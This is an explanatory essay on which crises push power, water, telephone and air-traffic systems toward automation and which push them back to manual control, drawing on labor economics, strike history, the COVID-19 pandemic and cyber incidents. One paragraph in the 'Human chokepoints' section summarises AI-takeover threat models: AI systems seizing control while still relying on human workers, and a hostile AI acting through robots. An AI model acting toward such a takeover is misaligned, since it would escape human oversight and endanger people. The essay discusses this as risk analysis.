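# Which Crises Push Critical Infrastructure Toward Automation and Which Push It Back to Manual Control

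## How infrastructure is controlled and what "manual" means

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a society, such as power, water, transport, communications and payments. Machines do most of the minute-to-minute work of running these systems. People watch the machines, repair them and step in when something goes wrong. Emergencies shift that division of work, and not always in the same direction. When illness or a strike keeps staff away, an operator has a reason to lean harder on the machines. When intruders get into the machines, the operator has a reason to send people out to work the equipment by hand, as three Ukrainian electricity distributors did in December 2015 after attackers opened their circuit breakers through the companies' own control screens, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). (E-ISAC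 is the North American electricity industry's center for sharing security information.)

Reporters and officials use "manual" for several quite different situations, so whether a crisis pushed a utility "back to manual" depends on which one they mean. Looking at everything between a single pump and the person in charge of it helps to tell these situations apart.

### One pump in Guelph

The pump sits in the Emma Well, which supplies drinking water to Guelph, Ontario. *New Control System and HMI Screens for a Municipal Ground Water Well* (Nasby, 2020) describes the station from the water utility's perspective. The pump, a 60-horsepower submersible, lifts about 35 liters of water a second out of the bedrock. Instruments measure the water level in the well, the pressure at the pump's outlet and the flow. The station then adds sodium hypochlorite (essentially strong bleach), holds the water in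 an underground chamber while the chlorine inactivates any viruses, and measures the remaining chlorine before the water enters the mains.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects these parts. It is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as a pump, valve or breaker. The PLC at the Emma Well reads the flow and adjusts the hypochlorite dose to hold a target concentration. Automatic interlocks shut the station down if the chlorine reading is too high or too low, and an automatic start-up sequence flushes stagnant water out of the chamber before the pump starts.

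Engineers call this arrangement a control loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the loop into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor takes a measurement, the controller compares it with a target (the "set point") and works out a correction, and the actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, carries out the correction. Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computers.

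SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) sits above the PLC and lets operators in a control room monitor and control distant equipment. Guelph's system connects 35 facilities, with about 55 PLCs and 75 large pumps, over a private fiber network. If a cable breaks, wireless links take over within 45 seconds. Operators use screens to check the state of each site and change set points.

Guelph staffs the system from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays. For the other 128 hours of the week, a network that serves 140,000 people runs with one on-call operator, whom the alarm servers contact if something goes wrong. This is normal operation at an ordinary, well-run utility. Because the system is already automated most of the time, a crisis that pushes toward automation adds to an already high level.

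A circuit breaker on the power grid is controlled through similar layers, with a local protective relay that automatically disconnects electrical equipment when it detects a fault. Stouffer and colleagues note that devices of this kind usually carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the control center. A large part of the reason is that they need to act quickly. Control loops cycle in milliseconds to minutes, while the control center in one of their example layouts collects routine readings from the field at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. A fault that the relay must clear in a fraction of a second may be over before the next routine reading reaches the control center.

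### What people leave when they "go manual"

There are three ways to run the Emma Well's pump. Under automatic control, the PLC starts and stops it according to its program. Under remote control, somebody in the control room sends a command through the SCADA servers, the network and the PLC to the motor. Under manual operation, somebody at the well works the switch or valve, with no command from the automatic or remote control system.

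This definition is narrower than the usual engineering one. Stouffer and colleagues define "manual mode" as a system that humans control completely, but they don't specify where the humans must be, so a dispatcher who opens a breaker with a mouse click might qualify. Location matters for the study of crises because remote control by a person depends on nearly all the same computers as automatic control. An intruder who takes over the dispatcher's screen can also operate the breaker.

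Nor does "going manual" tell anyone which layer the operators have abandoned.

The mildest version is isolation, which disconnects operational technology (OT) from all other networks but leaves the control system intact and the service running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance it developed with international partners, gives an example plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The company first stops remote workers from reaching the OT, then stops remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts every link between OT and non-OT systems, then the lower-priority links between OT systems, and finally isolates the OT environment completely. The agency warns that isolation will "trigger manual processes", since computers that used to exchange data no longer can. But this manual work might be a clerk reading figures over the phone to a neighboring utility,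 while the PLCs and relays can carry on as before.

If a utility also gives up SCADA, the control room can no longer monitor or operate equipment remotely, so staff have to drive out to read gauges and change settings. The PLC at each well can still run its own control loop if it was designed to, and relays on a grid can still trip on a fault.

Operating without the PLC is a bigger step. Many pumps have a three-position switch marked hand, off and auto, and "hand" is supposed to let a person run the motor directly. Trygar (2022), in *Back to Basics*, a training session for Florida water utilities, advises operators to make sure that the "hand" setting goes straight to the relay that runs the motor and does not rely on the PLC. (This relay switches the motor and is unrelated to the protective relays described above.) Some "hand" switches do send their signal through the PLC, so they appear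 to give manual control but stop working if the PLC fails.

Some automation may remain even without the PLC. Trygar recommends keeping simple local devices as a backup, such as a float switch, which turns a pump on or off as the water level moves a float. If those are lost too, a person has to read the tank with a tape measure or a pressure gauge (each pound per square inch represents 2.31 feet of water), do the arithmetic, and start or stop the pump.

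Stouffer and colleagues recommend designing systems to step down in order, from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with less automation and more operator involvement, to manual operation with no automation. Real plants don't always fail in this order. Trygar describes a large wastewater plant, called "Zulu City" in the account, where the main circuit board of the SCADA system failed at about 5 p.m. Without input from the SCADA system, the PLC went dormant and all the operating equipment stopped. The three control room monitors froze on their last image, which showed everything working, and two successive shift operators skipped their walking rounds. The failure came to light at around 6 a.m., when an arriving trainee asked why the plant smelled so bad and was so quiet. Recovery took more than three days.

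So the failure of the top layer caused the lower one to fail too, and nobody switched to manual control because nobody knew there was a reason to. The case shows that a plant can lose its automation without gaining any human control. It is a single anecdote from a training session, with the names changed, so it can't show how common such designs are.

News reports seldom give enough detail to tell these cases apart. After hackers hit water systems in several American states in July 2026, the summary of *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) stated that some utilities had switched to manual mode, taking their systems offline. That wording fits a utility that unplugged its SCADA and let its PLCs run just as well as one whose staff were throwing switches at every pump.

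### Human chokepoints

A human chokepoint is a step in a physical process that cannot proceed unless a person acts or gives approval. A system under automatic control can still have chokepoints. The Emma Well can pump overnight without an operator when it is on automatic control, so pumping is not a chokepoint. But someone has to restock the hypochlorite and replace the pump when it wears out, or the well will eventually stop. Manual operation adds a chokepoint at every start and stop. Returning to automatic control removes those but not the ones in supply and repair.

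Requiring a person to approve an action is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to perform it, at least when the approval passes through software. After the Ukrainian attack, E-ISAC discussed one remedy, control software that requires the operator to confirm a command. This would stop some mistakes and some intruders, but an intruder with full control of the operator's workstation might also be able to confirm the command. No intruder can refill a chemical tank remotely.

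Physical work on the power system still requires many people. Goldman Sachs estimates that the American power and grid industries will need around 500,000 additional workers by 2030, as reported in Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026). The jobs often take three to four years of training, and apprenticeships took in 45,000 people in 2024, short of the 65,000 needed each year. These figures describe growth, not the number of people needed to keep the present grid running, but they suggest that the industry can't yet buy machines to do this work instead.

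Writers on AI risk care about chokepoints because AI systems depend on people to supply their electricity. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out that if humans still built and maintained the power plants when they all died, AI systems might struggle to keep the grid running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, lists the ability to carry on without human support among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. That reliance could also shrink, and RAND warns of a future in which a single software update could let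 a hostile AI act through millions of robots.

### A mode, an investment or a rule

A crisis can change how infrastructure runs in three ways, and it's easy to take evidence of one for evidence of another.

A temporary operating mode is the quickest change to adopt and to drop. E-ISAC advises grid operators to be ready to switch quickly to "conservative operations", in which they pause control signals from any machine they no longer trust. They restore those signals once they have equipment known to be good. The manual mode that the water utilities adopted in July 2026 appears to have been a change of this kind. A utility can operate its valves by hand for a month and then return to the same system.

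A lasting investment changes what the operator can do in the next crisis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes physical separation, in which vital systems share no active equipment with other networks, from isolation, the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A utility can order isolation in an afternoon, but only if it has already bought the separate switches, routers and servers and tested the plan. Manual fallback, the preserved ability to change to manual operation, also has to be prepared in advance, with hardware, staff and practice. Investment can also favor automation. A utility that installs remote controls because its crews are sick will probably still have those controls when the crews return.

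A legal rule binds operators whether or not they remember the crisis that led to it, but official advice issued after a cyberattack can sound like a rule without being one. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on water system cybersecurity (EPA, 2023) opens with the disclaimer that it "does not impose legally binding requirements on any party". Guelph's Emma Well, however, is subject to binding rules. Ontario regulations require enough chlorine to remain in the water throughout the distribution system, and a provincial permit caps how much the well may draw in a day. Guelph uses the flowmeter to stay within the permit and the chlorine analyzer to show, in real time, that it meets the disinfection requirement, so the water quality rule has in practice become a reason to add instruments and computing.

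The three can change in different ways after the same event. An attack might force operators to run pumps by hand for a week, lead the utility to buy better automatic monitoring, and leave the law unchanged. Classifying that event simply as a shift toward manual control, or toward automation, would leave out most of what happened.

### A question for sorting the cases

One question may predict which way a crisis pushes: did it make workers scarce, make people too slow, or make the control system untrustworthy?

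The hypothesis is that a shortage of workers or a need to respond faster than people can favors automation, while an untrustworthy control system favors manual operation. If half the operators are absent, each remaining one has to cover more equipment, which remote and automatic control make possible. If a fault spreads faster than anyone can react, the response has to be automatic; Stouffer and colleagues say that humans may be unable to meet some timing requirements reliably. If an intruder might be sending commands over the network, it is safest to operate the equipment without using the network.

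The hypothesis could run into several problems. Operators short of staff might pay overtime or cut service instead of buying machines. An attack might move too fast for people to respond while also making the control system untrustworthy, in which case the hypothesis would predict both more automation and more manual control, and so offer no useful prediction. Manual operation also requires workers, so a cyberattack on a utility that can't fill its shifts would be a hard case. The hypothesis would be wrong if crises of distrust in control systems regularly left less human control than before, or if worker shortages regularly left more.

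## Worker shortages and strikes

The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American labor was scarce and expensive. Higher wages make a machine that replaces workers a better buy, but a labor shortage also leaves fewer people to use new equipment and reduces the profits that would pay for it. In most standard models of economic growth, these drawbacks outweigh the incentive to mechanize, and scarcity slows technological progress. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out the condition that determines whether scarcity speeds up or slows down technological progress.

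### When scarcity favors machines

Acemoglu's main model has many firms that make a product and one company that invents technology and sells it to them. Each firm's output y is

y = α^(−α) · (1 − α)^(−1) · G(L, Z, θ)^α · q^(1 − α)

L is labor, Z is the other inputs, such as capital and land, and θ is the level of technology. The firm buys a quantity q of machines that embody the technology, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much the machines matter relative to everything else. The constants at the front only simplify the algebra. G, the important part, describes how labor, other inputs and technology work together. Once the price of the machines is worked out, the inventor only has to choose the θ that maximizes G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ), where C is the cost of creating the technology.

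At the best θ, a little more technology adds as much to G as it adds to the cost. When the number of workers falls, the inventor will want a higher θ if the shortage makes additional technology more useful, and a lower θ if it makes it less useful. The direction of the change therefore depends on the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²G/∂L∂θ, which measures how an advance in technology changes the extra output from one more worker.

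Acemoglu calls a technology "strongly labor saving" if it lowers the value of an additional worker to the firm that uses it, and "strongly labor complementary" if it raises that value. Labor scarcity encourages the first kind and discourages the second. A machine that lets ten people do the work of twenty is labor saving in the everyday sense, but not in Acemoglu's if it makes an eleventh worker more valuable than before.

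Acemoglu gives a numerical example of the labor-saving case. Let

G = 3 · [θ · K^(1/3) + (1 − θ) · L^(1/3)] · T^(2/3)

with capital K and land T both fixed at 1, and let the technology cost 3θ²/2. Raising θ moves tasks from workers to capital. The best choice comes out as θ = 1 − L^(1/3). With labor at 1/64, the cube root is 1/4, so θ is 3/4 and the wage (the value of one more worker) is 4. Cut labor to 1/125, a loss of about half, and θ rises to 4/5 while the wage rises to 5. Had the technology stayed at 3/4, the wage would have reached 6.25. The machines therefore absorb part of the shortage, and the remaining workers get a smaller raise than they would have had without them.

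For the opposite case, take G = θ · √L, with a technology cost of θ²/2. This is a simple version of the Cobb-Douglas function, common in economics, in which inputs multiply one another. The best level of technology, θ, is √L, which is 10 with 100 workers and 7 with 49. Losing about half the workers lowers the level of technology by 30 percent, because this technology is useful only with workers to operate it. Acemoglu shows that labor scarcity always discourages innovation in models that use Cobb-Douglas functions with fixed exponents. In models where machines take over tasks one by one, scarcity tends to encourage innovation.

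A wage increase imposed from outside affects automation the way a worker shortage does, provided that firms still hire fewer people at higher wages after the technology has adjusted. So a strike that ends in a large raise could push firms toward automation even if everyone returns to work. In a version of the model where competitive firms choose their own technology, a shortage can lead them to adopt more machines, but small changes in technology don't raise net output, because the firms had already chosen what was best for them.

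The hypothesis that a shortage of workers favors automation should therefore hold for a system like the Emma Well's, which can run overnight unattended, because an extra night operator would add little. It should fail for a tool that helps a skilled operator diagnose faults, if the tool also makes a second skilled operator more valuable. Much control-room equipment does some of both, and a sales brochure is not enough to tell whether it raises or lowers the value of an additional operator.

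### Two experiments on farms

The best causal evidence comes from two studies of farms. Each examined a large, sudden loss of workers in some places but not others, which rarely happens in infrastructure.

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Much of the flooded land was cotton country, where white planters relied on low-paid Black laborers and sharecroppers. The Red Cross housed many of these families in refugee camps that local planters effectively controlled, and guards beat people who tried to leave. Many families moved north or to other states instead of going back. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970, comparing counties in the same state that had similar values before the flood but different shares of land flooded.

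Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others. The value of farm equipment showed no clear difference in 1930, but by 1940 it had risen by about 80 percent (0.59 log points) in flooded counties relative to the others. With controls for geography, such as rugged terrain and distance from the river, the increase was about 46 percent (0.38 log points). The number of tractors grew even faster in percentage terms, but from almost nothing. The 1940 estimate amounts to about four extra tractors per hundred farms.

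The gap between the flooded counties and others widened for decades, so it probably wasn't caused by farmers replacing destroyed equipment with newer models. That would have opened the gap right after the flood and closed it as other counties replaced their own equipment. The flooded counties also rebuilt their stock of mules and horses before they mechanized much, and counties along other big Southern rivers, which had no such flood, did not show the same pattern after 1927. These checks make the migration explanation fairly convincing, at least up to 1940. Later differences are harder to attribute to one flood.

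The planters seem to have lost cheap workers whom they could coerce, rather than workers in general. The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because white residents replaced many of the Black residents who left. The planters tried hard to keep the old system. Land values didn't jump after the flood, which suggests that landowners didn't expect to profit from being forced to modernize.

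The other experiment was deliberate. The United States ended the bracero program on December 31, 1964, mainly to raise wages and employment for American farm workers. The program had brought Mexican workers to American farms on seasonal contracts, almost half a million a year at the peak. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used state-level records from government archives to test whether wages and employment rose more after 1964 in states where braceros had made up a larger share of seasonal farm labor. In six states (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), that share was more than a fifth in 1955 and averaged about a third in the late 1950s. Other states had few or no braceros.

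Clemens and colleagues calculated how much wages should rise in a state that lost braceros who had made up 30 percent of its workforce. Wages should rise by about 12 percent if farms cannot adjust at all, and by about 3 percent if farms can only buy more of their usual equipment. If farms can also switch to methods or crops that need fewer workers, wages need not rise. The data were inconsistent with the first two predictions. Farm wages in the states that lost the most workers followed much the same path as in states that lost few, and rose more slowly than in states that had never had braceros. Employment of American workers did not detectably increase. Illegal migrants don't seem to have replaced the lost workers either, since arrests at the border barely rose in the following years.

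After the workers left, the farms managed without hiring replacements at higher pay. Clemens and colleagues attributed this to new machinery and a different mix of crops. The wage result alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and in a later draft they called their evidence on technology "suggestive".

In the bracero model, wages stay flat provided that a less labor-intensive method already exists and some farms already use it, so that others can copy them. Farmers grow less of a crop when no such machine exists for it, but a city can't cut back on drinking water in the same way. When a utility loses workers and has no proven machine to replace them, it has to find other workers or provide worse service. Both have happened often in the history of telephones and air traffic control.

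### The telephone exchange

Telephone switching is the clearest case of automation in infrastructure, and it happened very slowly. In the early network, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical replacement in 1889. According to the Richmond Fed, the Bell companies didn't reply when he offered to sell it to them. Managers thought human operators gave better and more flexible service. The independent companies that did buy Strowger's equipment often used it in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

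AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, came around to automatic switching in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found three reasons in the company's archives: manual service had become too complex, suitable operators were in short supply, and their wages were rising. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion connections. Big cities therefore needed better operators than small towns did, and more of them per call. The growth of the telephone network was producing the shortage, and AT&T made it worse by hiring only people who fitted a narrow profile, mostly young women. Feigenbaum and Gross think the company would have had trouble finding enough operators even in a wider pool.

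AT&T decided to adopt machine switching two years before the New England operators' strike of 1919, so the strike can't have caused that decision. An AT&T engineer was already urging the change at a company conference in 1916, and in 1917 headquarters advised the regional companies to adopt it in large cities with several exchanges. That advice listed the "labor problem" among the considerations, along with speed, accuracy and cost, and engineers expected the machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent. In April 1919 several thousand operators walked out across New England and stopped most telephone service there for nearly a week. AT&T opened its first dial exchange that November, in Norfolk, Virginia. The strike may have helped managers who already wanted dial service make their case. The raise that the strikers won also made operators more expensive, which in Acemoglu's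 model works in the same direction as a shortage.

Even the evidence for the shortage is clearer in memos than in data. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates on which hundreds of American cities changed to dial and found no link with local employment rates, which they used as a proxy for how hard it was to hire. They did find a strong link with city size. The shortage may have shaped the national decision but had little effect on which cities changed first, or a citywide employment rate may be too crude a measure of the supply of telephone operators.

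Dial exchanges handled 32 percent of the Bell system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978, almost 90 years after Strowger's invention. The change took this long even though AT&T had money, its own equipment factory and no serious competitor.

Besides connecting calls, telephone operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, helped people who had a wrong number, and handled emergencies. The rest of the business had grown up around them. Before a city could switch to dialing, the company had to replace the telephones, reprint the directories, rewire the exchange (and sometimes put up a new building), teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name, which a dial with only ten numbers couldn't transmit, so AT&T had to come up with the idea of adding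 letters.

Feigenbaum and Gross model this problem with a firm that carries out several activities. Each activity has its own task, and one central task is part of all of them. Automating a task saves money, and so does using the same kind of technology, manual or automatic, in tasks that have to fit together. Suppose that each activity costs a dollar before any savings, that automating one task saves 15 cents, and that matching technology saves 20. An all-manual activity then costs 80 cents. Automating only the central task saves 15 cents but loses the 20, which raises the cost to 85 cents. Automating everything lowers it to 50 cents. The firm is better off with no automation than with only the central task automated, and full automation means paying for every machine up front.

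A shortage of operators raises the cost of the manual system but doesn't make the half-automated one work, which limits how far a short emergency can advance automation. A utility that loses staff for a few weeks, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, can rely on automation it already has, but it can't rebuild its billing and buildings or change its customers' habits in that time.

Scale also mattered. Dial equipment was useful mainly for managing the complexity of large networks, and village exchanges were fairly simple. Small places waited until the equipment improved or the town grew. Once a place had switched to dial, the change lasted, unlike most arrangements for manual fallback.

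In smaller cities, the change to dial service cut the number of operators by nearly half. People still handled long-distance calls and inquiries, and the number of clerks and mechanics grew. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced the operators who lost their jobs through the census and found them more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid work or in none. Younger women entering the labor market found other jobs. This matters in union disputes over automation because the workers at the bargaining table are the ones who stand to lose.

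### The controllers' strike

Air traffic control is much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. On August 3, 1981, nearly 13,000 American controllers went on strike over pay and working hours. President Ronald Reagan gave them two days to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 of them, most of the workforce. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, suddenly had a severe shortage of skilled workers and a strong reason to avoid depending on controllers again.

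A few months after the 1981 strike, the FAA released its National Airspace System Plan, which proposed to rebuild the whole system for about $12 billion. The central project was the Advanced Automation System, a set of new computers and workstations for controllers. Later software would detect conflicts between flight paths, work out solutions and eventually send routine instructions to aircraft, with controllers handling exceptions. Fewer controllers would handle more traffic. Researchers had been working on these ideas since before 1981, but the strike made the program much easier to justify.

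Very little of this arrived as planned. The FAA gave IBM the main contract in 1988, but the software was far harder to write than expected, and the estimated cost rose from about $2.5 billion to about $7 billion. In 1994 the agency canceled large parts of the project and scaled back the rest. New displays reached all the centers that handle high-altitude traffic by about 2000, but a modern computer system for those centers was not fully in use until 2015, 34 years after the strike. Controllers also got software that warns of conflicts minutes ahead, though they still decide how to respond and instruct the pilot themselves.

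In the meantime the FAA reduced output, as the bracero model predicts for a crop with no machine. It cut the number of flights sharply in the first days and kept limits at the busiest airports for more than a year. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who hadn't joined the strike handled the remaining traffic. Over the next ten years the agency hired an average of more than 2,500 new controllers a year, each of whom needed years of training to qualify fully. It rebuilt the workforce almost from scratch and ended up with roughly the same division of labor between people and computers as before.

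The machinery to replace controllers didn't exist in 1981, whereas Strowger's switch had been around for 30 years when AT&T committed to automatic switching. Like call switching, air traffic control is also connected to everything else in its system. Pilots' procedures, airline schedules, radio equipment and safety rules all assume that a person is talking to the aircraft. An error is also much worse than a misconnected call. The tools that did arrive may well have been complementary in Acemoglu's sense, because a better display or an earlier warning makes a trained controller more useful rather than replacing one.

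Because the FAA hired so many controllers in the few years after the strike, they became eligible to retire at about the same time, and American controllers must stop controlling traffic at 56. Many of them retired in the 2000s. The agency has struggled to keep its numbers up since then, for other reasons as well, including budget fights and the closing of its academy early in the pandemic. At the end of September 2025 it employed about 13,000 controllers, roughly 6 percent fewer than ten years earlier, while the number of flights they handled had risen about 10 percent.

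The shortage of air traffic controllers worsened in autumn 2025, when a government shutdown left them working without pay and more of them stayed home. In November the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 of the country's busiest airports, beginning at 4 percent. As in 1981, the agency cut traffic because it had no automated system that could do the missing controllers' work.

The FAA's longer-term plans combine new equipment with more hiring. Congress provided $12.5 billion in July 2025 to replace old radars, radios, telephone lines and software, and the government aims to have a new system by the end of 2028. The FAA's hiring plan from the same summer called for at least 8,900 new controllers through 2028, including 2,200 in fiscal 2026. If the agency expected software to take over the job within a few years, it would have little reason to recruit people whose training alone could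 last that long. AI has improved greatly since IBM's troubles in the early 1990s, and a technical obstacle from 1994 may no longer exist. But any replacement would still have to be certified and made to work with everything around it.

### A contract against machines

The fired controllers had little bargaining power because their strike was illegal and the government was willing to accept fewer flights for as long as it took. Workers with more bargaining power can use a strike to secure a role for themselves in the system.

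On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned after three days with a promise of a raise of about 62 percent over six years, but without a deal on automation. The union and employers reached that deal in January 2025, under the threat of a second strike, and members approved the contract in February.

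The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without any human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment, such as yard cranes that stack containers by themselves for part of the cycle, but they must agree with the union on staffing, and they promised additional jobs with new cranes of this type. The union had wanted to ban partial automation as well. The agreement creates a human chokepoint, a step that requires a person because of the contract, even though the technology might not need one.

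The limits that dockworkers win on automation can change with each new contract. The East and Gulf Coast contract, which runs until September 30, 2030, raises pay by more than half. By Acemoglu's reasoning, this makes machines that replace dockworkers more attractive to employers, but the same contract limits their use. Dockworkers' unions do not always insist on such limits. On the West Coast, a different union accepted mechanization in 1960 in return for money and job guarantees. Its 2008 contract gave employers the right to automate terminals, and some in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since done so.

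## The COVID-19 pandemic

When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the FAA could borrow controllers from the military. Borrowing staff is harder in a pandemic, because the organizations that could lend them may be short of workers too. *PES Report Ensuring Service Continuity During the Pandemic*, an IEEE-USA InSight article by Emanuel Bernabeu of the grid operator PJM, quotes a 2010 report by the US Department of Energy and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. That report predicted that the first effect of a pandemic would be "the absence of critical personnel who operate the grid". In early 2020 utilities everywhere had to plan for that absence at once, so the year is a good test of whether a shortage of workers pushes infrastructure toward automation.

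### Living at the control room

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) balances electricity supply and demand for a state of nearly 20 million people. On March 23, 2020, 37 of its staff moved into trailers at its two control centers near Albany and stayed for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). The group, all volunteers, consisted of 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two catering staff.

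NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020) describes how seven operators at a time worked 12-hour shifts. The day crew worked at one site and the night crew at the other, about 15 miles away, so that neither crew could infect the other. A worker who also lived on site sterilized the control room between shifts. The two shifts needed only 14 operators, so more than half of the group's operators were in reserve on any given day.

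NYISO could not have hired substitutes for its operators, because they train for months on software that shows "tens of thousands of data points being updated every six seconds", as operations manager Jon Sawyer told Greentech Media for *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. Operators look for abnormal patterns and keep a plan ready for the next thing that could go wrong. If NYISO had lost both control centers, the last fallback was for trained staff at two utilities to take over, with Con Edison running the southern half of the state and National Grid the northern half.

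The control room already had many computers, but they seem mostly to complement labor, in Acemoglu's sense, rather than replace it. The pandemic also gave the operators unfamiliar work. With offices closed, daytime demand fell to levels that one shift supervisor had never seen, and voltage tended to climb, so the operators had to concentrate on keeping it within safe limits. Software built for ordinary conditions might have coped with this, but trying it then would have been risky.

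PJM, which manages the high-voltage grid for 65 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, made much the same choice. It lengthened shifts from eight hours to 12, turned a training facility into a third control room, and in April housed its operators on site for a month. It also trained a reserve that included recent retirees. The new automation Bernabeu mentions is machine-learning software that would advise these reserve operators, who lacked the "tribal knowledge" of experienced ones. Such software could make retirees and trainees more useful and veterans easier to replace, but it was still being researched when PJM needed operators.

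Neither organization reported running out of operators. Both acted early to prevent a shortage, so their experience shows how organizations respond to the threat of one. The New York Power Authority (NYPA), a state-owned electricity company, came closer to an actual shortage. According to NYPA (2020), it isolated its remaining transmission operators in the Mohawk Valley by having them live at work from December 27, 2020, because too many essential staff were already in quarantine or on other COVID-related leave.

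Outside the control rooms, companies postponed maintenance. Owners of power lines and power plants usually take equipment out of service for maintenance in spring and fall, when demand is low. In PJM's territory, these planned outages fell by about 37 percent in spring 2020, partly because owners were protecting their crews. Bernabeu points out that they could not postpone maintenance indefinitely, and PJM expected a rush of it in the fall. Like the FAA's flight limits, the delays reduced the amount of work done, but a utility's customers may not notice delayed maintenance for a season.

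The plans that came out of this experience also concerned people. Two years later, NYISO had added vaccination requirements, testing and contact tracing to its emergency procedures, according to Governing's *State Grid Operator Boosts Emergency Plans to Keep Lights On*.

### Remote access

Most other staff quickly switched to logging in remotely. PJM sent all non-essential employees home by March and let only operators into its control rooms. An engineer at home can use remote access to reach a computer at the office or plant. A person still gives the commands, so this is not automation, but each command now depends on a longer chain of networks and software. A shortage of people on site can therefore make the system easier to attack without changing which tasks are done by people and which by machines.

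An early measurement comes from *Trends in Internet Exposure* (2020) by Shodan, a search engine that continually scans the internet for devices that respond. Its data up to March 29, 2020, showed a rise over the previous month in the number of machines exposing Remote Desktop Protocol, a common way to control a Windows computer remotely. Shodan first reported growth of 41.5 percent, a figure repeated in Help Net Security's *RDP and VPN use soars, increasing enterprise cyber risk*. Shodan then found that it had counted addresses in a newer format (IPv6) for March 2020 but not for earlier months. The corrected data still showed growth, but much less.

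Shodan also saw a "worrying increase" in industrial control systems reachable from the internet. The increase was smaller than for other kinds of connection, but it came after the number had stagnated. The protocols involved had no authentication or other security, so anyone who can reach such a device can try sending it commands without a password.

The pattern varied widely between countries. Kopriva (2020), in *Couple of interesting Covid-19 related stats*, compared Shodan's counts with lockdown dates. In Canada, the number of addresses exposing remote desktops rose significantly during restrictions and stayed fairly high afterward. In the United States, the number fell at the start of the year and then stayed roughly flat, apart from a few temporary increases. Kopriva suggests that American organizations may have routed remote workers through virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt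 connections and check who is connecting. Counts of exposed devices miss most remote access that is carefully secured, so they don't measure how much utilities used remote access overall.

The industrial increase didn't last either, at least in the worldwide total. In May 2021, Shodan detected about 80,800 addresses with some kind of industrial system behind them, significantly fewer than a year earlier (Kopriva, 2021, *Number of industrial control systems on the internet is lower*). The total doesn't separate systems that run vital processes from those that run the central heating in someone's house.

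Attackers also showed more interest. Vumetric's *Pandemic Leads to Rise in Industrial Systems Targeted Via RDP* (2020) reports that the security company Kaspersky detected attempts to guess remote desktop passwords on 0.16 percent of the industrial computers it protected in February 2020 and 0.33 percent in May, with a slight drop in June. The share doubled from a very low base, and most of the attempts may have failed. The danger was still real, since attackers reached American water systems through remote connections in 2026.

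### What happened at Oldsmar

For two years the standard example of this danger was a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. On February 5, 2021, an operator reported seeing the mouse pointer move on its own and open the treatment controls. The setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, which plants use in small amounts to control acidity, rose from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). The operator immediately lowered it again. The plant used TeamViewer, a desktop-sharing program that let people remotely use a computer with access to the controls.

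The county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced an intrusion. He said the public was never in danger because the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply and a second chemical check would have caught it, according to Fortune's *Why water plants are so vulnerable to hackers* (2021). The city took steps to block further remote access. On February 11, the FBI and other federal agencies issued a joint advisory calling the event a cyberattack, according to Civil Engineering's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021).

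The reported cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply may never have happened. In March 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that it was a "non-event", probably an error by the same employee who was credited with catching it. He said that the FBI had reached this conclusion after a four-month investigation. The FBI told the Tampa Bay Times that it had not found evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023).

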